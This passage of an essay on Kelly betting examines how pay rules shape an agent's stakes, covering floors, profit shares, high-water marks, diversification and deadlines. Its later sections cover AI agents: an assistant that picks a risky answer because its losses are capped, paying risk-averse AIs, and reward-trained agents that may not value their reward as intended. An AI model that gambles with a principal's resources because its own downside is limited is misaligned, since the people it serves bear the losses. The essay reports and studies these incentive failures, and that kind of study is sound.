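The agent cares only about its average pay, but it still chooses the Kelly stake. It does the same in a longer game, where each doubling of the fund earns it another $69.31. A principal with a different utility function needs a different pay rule. Pay of a + b√W would make the same agent stake Tom's 38.5%, and pay of a − b/W would make it stake Harriet's 10.1%.

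A pay rule that breaks the condition can still produce the right stake at first. Suppose the agent earns W − ½(W − 1)². With a fund of 1, it stakes exactly the Kelly amount on any favourable even-money coin. But its pay peaks when the fund reaches 2, so once the fund has doubled, the agent has no reason to bet again.

(If the pay comes out of the principal's own money, W in these formulas has to be what the principal keeps.)

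### When a plain share is enough

An agent with log utility needs no special payment rule if it is paid a share k of the whole fund and owns nothing else. Its utility is then ln(kW) = ln k + ln W, which meets the condition, so it stakes 20%. The share must be of the whole fund, not just the profit.

This fails when the agent has outside wealth, which is why the fund manager with savings of 1 and a tenth of the returns wanted to bet the whole fund. If the manager had moved all the savings into the fund and been paid only a share of the total, the preferred stake would have gone back to 20%.

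Pay that rises faster than wealth doesn't always cause over-betting either. A log-utility agent paid kW² has utility ln k + 2 ln W and again stakes 20%.

Robert Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) covers the general case for groups that share the proceeds of a gamble, and Stephen Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) covers it for a principal and an agent. A sharing rule can make both parties want the same gambles, and it can put the risk on whoever minds it less, but these two aims usually conflict. A risk-neutral agent doesn't mind risk, so the efficient arrangement gives the principal a fixed sum and the agent the rest, as if the agent had bought the fund. The agent then stakes everything. The principal wouldn't object if the agent could always pay the fixed sum, but an agent that has lost everything can't pay it.

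Wilson's and Ross's results show that a payment rule can meet both aims for every gamble only if the two parties' risk tolerance rises with wealth at the same rate, and the rule is then linear. Risk tolerance is −u′/u″, which is w for Dick, 2w for Tom and w/2 for Harriet. A proportional share therefore works well if Dick hires another Dick or Tom hires another Tom, but not if Dick hires Tom.

### What a floor does to log pay

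Under log pay, the amount the agent owes grows without limit as the fund approaches zero, and no real agent can pay that. The obvious repair is to set a minimum pay of zero.

With a and b at $100, the formula gives zero pay when the fund falls to about 0.37. Suppose the fund is at 0.3 with one flip left. Winning with a 20% stake would raise it only to 0.36, so the agent would earn nothing. Staking everything gives the agent a 60% chance of doubling the fund to 0.6 and earning $48.92, so it stakes everything.

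The agent overbets even when the fund is well above the floor. On the last flip, it bets the whole fund whenever the fund is below about 0.99, because it collects the full reward for a win and escapes most of the penalty for a loss. With two flips left and a fund of 1, its best first stake is about 43% of the fund. On the second flip, it bets 20% after a win and everything after a loss.

The floor also makes the agent willing to risk rare disasters. Suppose an investment has a 99% chance of gaining 5% and a 1% chance of losing everything. A log-utility principal would never put the whole fund into it. An agent that does so gets $103.83 on average, more than it gets from the best stake on the coin.

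A higher base salary helps. With a at $500 and b still at $100, the formula doesn't reach zero until the fund has lost over 99% of its value. The agent now turns down the disastrous investment, since a 1% chance of losing about $500 outweighs the gain. It bets everything on the last coin flip only if the fund is below about 0.018, and the chance that a Kelly bettor's wealth ever falls that far is less than 2%. But the principal has to pay five times as much, and the agent still has nothing to lose once the fund is nearly gone, so it would be sensible to take the fund away from the agent before that point.

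### Sharing the gains but not the losses

Many fund managers receive a share of profits and owe nothing for losses. This contract has a floor at the starting wealth, and it leads a risk-neutral agent to take bets that lose money on average. Suppose a coin wins only 40% of the time at even money, and the agent gets 20% of any gain. The agent earns an average of 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 cents per dollar staked, so it bets everything, even though the bet loses an average of 20 cents per dollar.

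An agent that shares gains but not losses also prefers long shots. A bet that wins one time in ten and pays 7 to 1 loses 20 cents per dollar on average, but earns the agent 14 cents. The favourable 60/40 coin earns it only 12 cents. Linear pay avoids this problem because an agent that also shares the losses refuses any bet that loses money on average.

Future fees can restrain such an agent. Hedge funds often use a high-water mark, so the manager earns a fee only on profits that take the fund above its previous peak. Suppose the agent can bet on the 40% coin today and on coins with a 90% chance of winning later, and the principal pays the 20% fee separately.

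| 90% coins to come | Expected fees if it skips the 40% coin | Expected fees if it stakes everything on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.224 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.483 |

When two good coins are still to come, the agent doesn't bet on the bad one, because losing the fund would cost it too much in later fees. It still stakes everything on each good coin.

In *High-Water Marks: High Risk Appetites?* (2009), Panageas and Westerfield studied a contract with no fixed end date. They found that even a risk-neutral manager then puts a constant, limited fraction of the fund into risky assets, like an investor with power utility, because raising the risk improves the chance of a fee soon but endangers later fees. They concluded that one-sided fees cause reckless betting when combined with a fixed end date, but not by themselves. This limits the danger, but the manager's fraction need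 not equal the Kelly fraction or any other fraction the investors want.

### Gambles without an edge

Some well-known work on contracts seems to recommend proportional pay, which causes over-betting here. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) considers an agent who works to produce output and can then gamble with it. The gambles are free to the agent and leave average output unchanged. For example, an agent with output of 90 could swap it for an even chance of 60 or 120.

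The agent gambles wherever its utility curves upward as output rises. If it earns $1 for each unit of output above 100, an output of 90 earns it nothing, but swapping that output for a gamble can earn it $10 on average. Barron and colleagues prove that the principal can do no better than to offer pay that removes this temptation at every level of output.

When an agent is risk-neutral and its pay has a floor, the best contract for the principal is linear in output. Concentrating pay on the highest outputs would be a cheap way to reward effort when fines are limited, but it would encourage the agent to gamble. Linear pay favors high outputs as much as the principal can without encouraging gambling.

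Their result holds whatever the principal's attitude to risk. If the principal is risk-averse, linear pay is the only optimal contract, because it makes the agent carry more of the risk than a flattening pay curve would. Their model differs from the coin game because its gambles have no edge, not because the coin game's principal has log utility. On linear pay, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent to a fair gamble and may as well decline it, but if the gamble has even a tiny edge, the same agent stakes all it can.

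Their remedy for upward curves, applied to the log pay with a floor, replaces the lower part of the curve with a straight line. With a and b at $100, the agent earns $100 × W when the fund is below 1 and $100 + $100 ln W when it is above. The agent no longer gains from any fair gamble. But with a fund of 1 and one flip of the favourable coin left, it stakes 50%, which is more than its principal wants, because a loss reduces its pay by less than it would under the log rule.

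### When the human still owes

An AI agent's rewards can have a floor that nobody chose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent with a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget hits zero, the process stops. The agent then gains and loses nothing more, but the human it works for may still have debts.

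Borrowing can lead an agent to make an investment that loses money on average. Suppose an agent with 1 borrows 4 and puts all 5 into an investment that is equally likely to gain 40% or lose 50%. The investment gains 2 or loses 2.5, an average loss of 0.25. But the agent can lose only its own 1, so its expected reward is +0.5, and it makes the investment.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant whose user will leave if the user's satisfaction, now at 10, falls to zero. The assistant has one question left and can answer it in three ways.

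| Answer | Possible change in satisfaction | True mean | Mean when losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The human would want the moderate answer, but the assistant gives the very detailed one. Setting the reward for the worst outcome to −1,000 changes nothing, since the assistant loses at most 10 points. The designer can instead raise the reward for the neutral outcome, which only the request for more detail produces. But that reward would have to exceed 9, so the assistant would also stop giving moderate answers, which were best for the human. If every action could lead to the bad outcome, no change to the rewards for outcomes could rule it out.

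Lengthening the agent's horizon is another remedy, because an agent that expects many more rounds has a reason to survive. In one example, the agent stopped choosing the risky action when the horizon rose from 100 steps to 200. The longer horizon works in that model because the size of each reward doesn't depend on the budget. It wouldn't restrain the all-in bettor, who stakes everything however many rounds are left.

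### Paying a risk-averse AI

Forethought wants AI systems to be risk-averse about their own money. It argues that such an AI could still manage someone else's, because the right payments can give it any chosen attitude to its user's wealth. Hedge funds already use bonuses similarly, since most traders are cautious with their own money and the funds want them to be bolder with the fund's.

Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the exponential kind of utility, in the form u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), with w in dollars. Putting this into the matching condition for a log-utility principal gives

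s(W) = −100 × ln(1 − b ln W)

With b = 0.1 and a fund that starts at 1, the payments are as follows.

| Final fund | Pay |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −$20.72 |
| 0.5 | −$6.70 |
| 1 | $0 |
| 2 | $7.18 |
| 100 | $61.71 |
| 10,000 | $253.87 |
| 22,026 | no finite sum is enough |

An AI with this utility function would stake 20% on the coin for a few dollars in pay. The rule also works whatever the AI already owns, because a CARA agent's savings don't affect its choices. A log-utility agent's pay has to depend on its savings.

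The last row shows a limit to Forethought's claim. CARA utility can never exceed 1, while log utility has no upper limit, so the two can match only up to some level of wealth. A smaller b raises that level and makes all the payments smaller. The payments can therefore make an AI with CARA utility act as if it had log utility, or were risk-neutral, only over a limited range of wealth.

The same equation appears in a training method that Forethought proposes, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning. The AI receives real money during ordinary training, in amounts chosen so that its utility from the accumulated money equals a constant plus a multiple of its total reward. If the reward were the change in the logarithm of the fund, with no discounting and b = 0.1, the method would produce exactly the payments in the table. Forethought notes that the formula works only if the rewards and accumulated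 payments are capped. It adds that the AI learns nothing about risk from a task with only two possible rewards, because every agent maximizes its chance of the larger one. To fix this, Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success.

Developers can't yet give an AI a precise utility function. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train this same CARA function into four open-weight models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as if it always had the description in front of it. Two models from Google's Gemma family took on the character almost fully, while two from Alibaba's Qwen family improved much less. On test gambles close to the point of indifference, the larger Gemma model was too cautious every time.

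The pay rule tolerates errors of this kind. Under the payments in the table, an AI twice as risk-averse as the designer thinks stakes about 18% on a single flip, and a completely risk-neutral AI stakes about 22%. The payments are small enough that the curve of the AI's own utility hardly affects the stake, which depends mostly on the logarithm in the formula. The rule tolerates less error as the payments grow. With a fund of 1,000, the risk-neutral AI would stake about 29% on the last flip.

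Dhoot and colleagues also found that all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This side effect may matter more, because an agent that cares less about the future has less reason to protect its later fees.

### Does the agent want the pay?

All of these rules assume that the agent values its pay as the designer intended. That is a fair guess for a human trader, but an agent trained with rewards doesn't necessarily want them.

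An agent trained with log rewards on the 60/40 coin might learn to value the logarithm of wealth. It might equally learn to stake a fifth of whatever it has, which earns just as much reward on that coin. On a coin that wins 90% of the time, an agent that values log wealth would stake 80%, while one that learned the fixed stake would still bet 20%. Testing on unfamiliar bets can expose this difference, but only for the kinds of bet that somebody thinks to test. The log-trained agent in Baumann and colleagues' experiment staked about 10% where Kelly recommends 25%, which shows that training can fail to produce the Kelly stake even on the bet it uses.

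Forethought gives a related reason for paying AIs with real money rather than points. An AI might learn to be cautious about points but still gamble boldly for something else it cares about. Money is harder to separate from an AI's other aims because it can buy most of what an AI might want, so Forethought expects that training an AI to be cautious with money would also shape those aims. It calls this a conjecture and accepts that caution learned on small gambles may not carry over to enormous ones.

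An AI offered real money may doubt that it will be paid. If its doubt is the same for every outcome, it still chooses the right stake, because the doubt shrinks all differences in expected utility by the same factor. If it doubts large payments more than small ones, winning becomes less attractive and it bets too little.

Applying the condition also requires knowing the principal's utility function, and few people could write theirs down. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of three papers from Rethink Priorities in 2024, treats this as a central problem for AI agents that act on someone's behalf. It distinguishes between an agent that is the user's proxy and one that is more like an off-the-shelf tool, and argues that the two call for different approaches to risk. A proxy for Harriet should bet as she would, while a tool could come with a fixed and stated attitude to risk, and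 Harriet could choose a different tool.

The choice also matters to the developer, since a reckless agent can expose the company to legal claims and damage its reputation. Rethink Priorities also compares ways of fitting an agent to its user, such as imitating the user's past choices or modelling the user's preferences, and finds that some ways of collecting the necessary data are much more reliable than others. The data matter because any mistake about the principal's preferences carries over into the pay rule and then into the agent's bets. If Harriet's adviser wrongly assumed that she had log utility and paid a risk-neutral agent a + b ln W, the agent would stake 20% on the coin, and Harriet would be no better off than if the agent had never bet.

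## When does a principal want stakes above Kelly's?

In most of the examples so far, the agent's account holds all the principal's money. If the principal has more money elsewhere, they may want a stake that looks reckless for the account alone.

### A small account

As noted earlier, a log-utility principal with 1 in the agent's account and about 100 elsewhere wants the agent to stake the whole account on a single flip of the 60/40 coin. In general, if the account holds W and the principal has H elsewhere, the best share of the account to stake on one flip is

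0.2 × (1 + H/W), up to a limit of 100%

*Practical Finance* (Choi, Liu and Liu, 2025) applies the same reasoning to retirement savings, with H as the present value of a person's future earnings. In one example, a cautious investor with no future earnings would hold 15.5% of their savings in shares, but would hold 93% if their future earnings were worth five times their savings. *Life-Cycle Investing and Leverage* (Ayres and Nalebuff, 2008) goes further and advises young people to borrow to buy shares, then invest more cautiously when they are older. Using stock data back to 1871, it estimates that this gives 19% more expected wealth at retirement than always holding 100% in shares.

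The right share of the account to stake falls as the account grows. For a principal with 99 elsewhere, it drops below 100% once the account passes 24.75, to about 60% at 50 and 22% at 1,000. An expected-money maximizer keeps staking everything, so it suits this principal only while the account is small. The principal can keep the account small by withdrawing winnings and refilling it after each loss. If the account starts every round at 1, staking all of it is right as long as the principal has at least 5 in total.

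If the principal can't refill the account, losing it also means missing every later bet. A win is 1.5 times as likely as a loss, so the agent should stake its last dollar only if a dollar in the account after a win is worth at least two-thirds as much as a dollar after a loss. With w in the account and n flips left, working backwards gives a ratio of 99/(99 + 2ⁿw) if the agent stakes everything each time. The agent should therefore stake everything only if 2ⁿw, the result of winning every remaining flip, is no more than 49.5. An account of 1 is small enough with five flips left but not with six.

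Over 1,000 flips, the principal would want a stake close to 20% of the account. Staking everything on the first flip and 20% on the rest would be worth less than 1/300 as much to them as staking 20% on every flip.

The formula also assumes that the rest of the principal's money is safe. Choi and colleagues reduce the share in stocks for people whose earnings rise and fall with the stock market. In the extreme case, a principal with 100 gives 1 to each of 100 agents, who all bet on the same flip. Each account is only 1% of the principal's wealth, but if every agent stakes everything, the principal has a 40% chance of losing it all, so each agent should stake only 0.2.

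### Many separate coins

The answer is different if each agent bets on a separate coin. *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang, 2008) studies a bettor who plays several identical, independent games at once and divides their wealth afresh each round. For two coins that each win with probability p, the paper finds that the best stake on each is (2p − 1)/(4p² − 4p + 2). For five or more coins there is no such formula, and the stakes have to be calculated numerically. These are the results for the 60/40 coin.

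| Coins per round | Kelly stake on each | Total stake | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 38.5% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 82.7% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 99.9% | 15.4% |

The total stake never reaches 100%, because all the coins might lose at once. With ten coins, this happens about once in 9,500 rounds and leaves the bettor with about a thousandth of their wealth. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* extends the calculation to up to 200 independent bets with different odds and finds that the best total stake is also close to 100% when there are many bets.

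A log-utility principal could therefore benefit from using ten agents that each maximize expected money. The principal would keep 0.1% of their wealth in reserve, divide the rest equally among the agents, give each agent a different coin to bet on, and redivide the money after every round. Giving all the money to one such agent would be riskier, because betting everything on one coin has the same expected return as spreading the money over ten, so the agent has no reason to spread it.

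Redividing the money is essential. Suppose 1,000 agents start with 1 each, bet everything on their own coins every round and keep what they win. On average, 0.8 of them still have money after 14 rounds, and the chance that any of them has money after 30 is about 0.02%. If the principal instead pools and redivides the money each round, the total after 14 rounds is typically about 12,800, although the mean total is the same in both cases.

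Biologists and physicists have studied the same effect as a possible reason for cooperation. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (2015) models organisms whose resources grow by a random percentage each period. A lone organism with average growth μ and volatility σ has a long-run growth rate of μ − σ²/2, which rises to μ − σ²/(2N) if N organisms share equally after every period. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) gives the example of farmers who exchange their own produce for a fixed basket of goods.

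Adding bettors is a poor substitute for having them share their wealth. *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008) finds that the average wealth of separate bettors stays close to its expected value only while the number of rounds is small compared with the logarithm of the number of bettors. Increasing the number of all-in agents from 1,000 to a million only doubles the number of rounds before the expected number of survivors falls below one, from 14 to 28.

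### Copies that make the same mistakes

If 1,000 copies of an AI model bet on the same flip, they win and lose together, so they are no safer than one agent with all the money. Copies that bet on different events may also lose together if they misjudge the odds in the same way. Suppose that in half of all rounds every bet they choose has a 90% chance of winning, and in the other half every bet has a 30% chance. Each bet wins 60% of the time overall, but even with an unlimited number of bets, the Kelly bettor would stake only 62.5% of their wealth in total, because a bad round loses 40% of whatever they stake.

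Language models share many of their errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from the same model were worth about as much as 1.1 independent answers, because the model made nearly the same error on a question each time. Thirty answers from different models were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. Debate brought the agents' answers much closer together but barely reduced their shared error.

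Larger models have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three forecasters whose errors are this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similar their trades were after removing the part that responded to mispricing. The remaining parts were so correlated that averaging over any number of models could cut the variance by only about half. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and using models from different companies made no significant difference. A principal therefore can't count on better models, or a mix of suppliers, to provide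 independent bets.

These studies measured how similar judgements were, not losses on a shared bankroll. If the odds are known and the coins are independent, copies of one model diversify as well as any other agents. Shared errors matter when the agents have to estimate the odds or choose the bets.

### A target and a deadline

A principal who must repay a debt by Friday may care only about having enough money by then. If an even-money bet has a 40% chance of winning, both a Kelly bettor and an expected-money maximizer would refuse it. But a principal who has $100 and needs $200 has a 40% chance of getting it if they stake everything at once. If they bet $1 at a time, their chance is less than one in 10¹⁷.

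*How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) cites a proof by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage that the boldest play gives the best chance of reaching a target when the odds are unfavourable. The smallest possible bets give the best chance when the odds are favourable and there is no deadline. Doubling $100 on the 60/40 coin takes 500 flips on average with $1 bets. Staking about 10% of current wealth takes 45 flips and still succeeds 99.99% of the time.

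In *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026) study favourable bets with a deadline. A statistician bets imaginary money against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If the money reaches 20 times its starting level, the statistician rejects the hypothesis. The chance of rejecting a true hypothesis this way is at most 5%. The deadline is the limit on how much data the statistician can collect.

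In one example, a statistician is testing the hypothesis that a coin is fair, but it really lands heads 60% of the time. The statistician has 20 flips left and still needs to multiply the money by 20.

| Plan | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Stake 20% (Kelly) | 0.086% |
| Stake 75% | 13% |
| Stake 100% | 7.8% |
| Best possible plan, with changing stakes | 22% |

The Kelly bettor can afford only one loss. A bettor who stakes 75% reaches the target with six straight wins, and can recover from as many as four losses if all the other flips win. Staking everything requires five straight wins at the start. (The last two figures follow from the odds and are not in the paper.)

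Taga and colleagues call a bettor behind schedule if reaching the target in time requires a growth rate higher than the Kelly growth rate. In the example, the bettor needs 0.150 per flip and the Kelly stake provides 0.020. Their result for this case also requires that the Kelly bettor be unable to reach the target in half the remaining rounds, even by winning them all, and that the bolder bettor need much less luck. As for long-horizon investors, I measures how surprising the necessary run of results is. The bolder stake's I must be less than half the Kelly stake's, with an extra margin that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. In the example, the bolder stake's I is 0.081, and half the Kelly stake's is 0.132. This comparison leaves out the extra margin, but the probabilities in the table confirm that the bolder stake is better.

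Under similar conditions, a bettor who is ahead of schedule can do better by staking less than Kelly. In another example, a bet wins 99% of the time at 4 to 1, and the bettor has five rounds to multiply their money by about 55. The Kelly stake is 98.75% of the bettor's money, so one early loss puts the target out of reach, which limits the chance of success to 97%. Staking three-quarters of the Kelly amount leaves enough money to recover from one loss and raises the chance to 99.9%.

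These results compare fixed stakes and give conditions under which a different stake is sure to be at least as good as Kelly's. Taga and colleagues also calculated the best choice at each point in a 100-round test where the bettor could stake half Kelly, Kelly or the largest possible amount. The best choice was half Kelly when the bettor was ahead of schedule for reaching the target, Kelly when roughly on schedule and the largest stake when behind. In their hardest test, half Kelly was never the best choice. An agent that always goes all in would suit this principal only when the principal was behind, and it would have to stop once it reached the target.

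### Money for a large cause

A principal who values money linearly wants the stakes that maximize expected money. People rarely value their own spending this way, but some donors argue that they should value charitable money almost linearly. If $1,000 protects a certain number of people from malaria, $2,000 may protect nearly twice as many.

*Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (Christiano, 2013) starts from the argument that one donor's money is a tiny part of what a cause receives, so doubling it hardly changes the value of the next dollar, even if the cause as a whole has diminishing returns. The donor is like the principal with a small account. Suppose a donor holds 1, other donors hold 999 in cash, and the value of the cause's funding is the logarithm of the total. By the earlier rule, the donor should stake everything on the 60/40 coin when eight or fewer flips remain, but not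 when nine remain.

Christiano objects that donors usually invest in the same markets, so they gain and lose together. If everyone bets on the same flip, a small donor's best stake depends on what the others stake. When the others stake 20%, the small donor's expected gain is worth exactly as much to the cause as the expected loss, so the donor can stake any amount. The donor should stake everything if the others stake only 10%, to bring the total closer to 20%, and nothing if they stake 30%.

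Christiano still favours risky investments. He thinks the marginal value of money to most causes falls more slowly than logarithmic utility implies, and he suspects other altruists invest too cautiously. In his view, a small donor should hold mostly risky assets to offset their caution.

*Against much financial risk tolerance* argues for more caution, and its commenters disputed how quickly the value of extra money diminishes. One argued that it diminishes more slowly for charitable giving than for personal spending because a donor can always help more people. Another agreed that this made the value of money roughly linear for global poverty, but pointed out that new recipients become harder to find.

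Even a slight departure from linear utility matters when the donor can bet repeatedly. A donor whose utility is wealth to the power 0.9 would stake about 97% of their wealth on each flip of the 60/40 coin. This donor would still almost certainly lose nearly everything in a long game, but would hold back a little money on each flip.

The size of the charity matters too. In *When should altruists be financially risk averse*, Brian Tomasik advises donors to be roughly risk-neutral about large charities that can easily expand, but risk-averse about small new ones. A new charity's first few employees may be far better qualified than the next ones it could hire, so extra money soon does less good. Tomasik argues that if the charity also has only a few funders, making sure it has enough money to get started matters more than the chance of a windfall.
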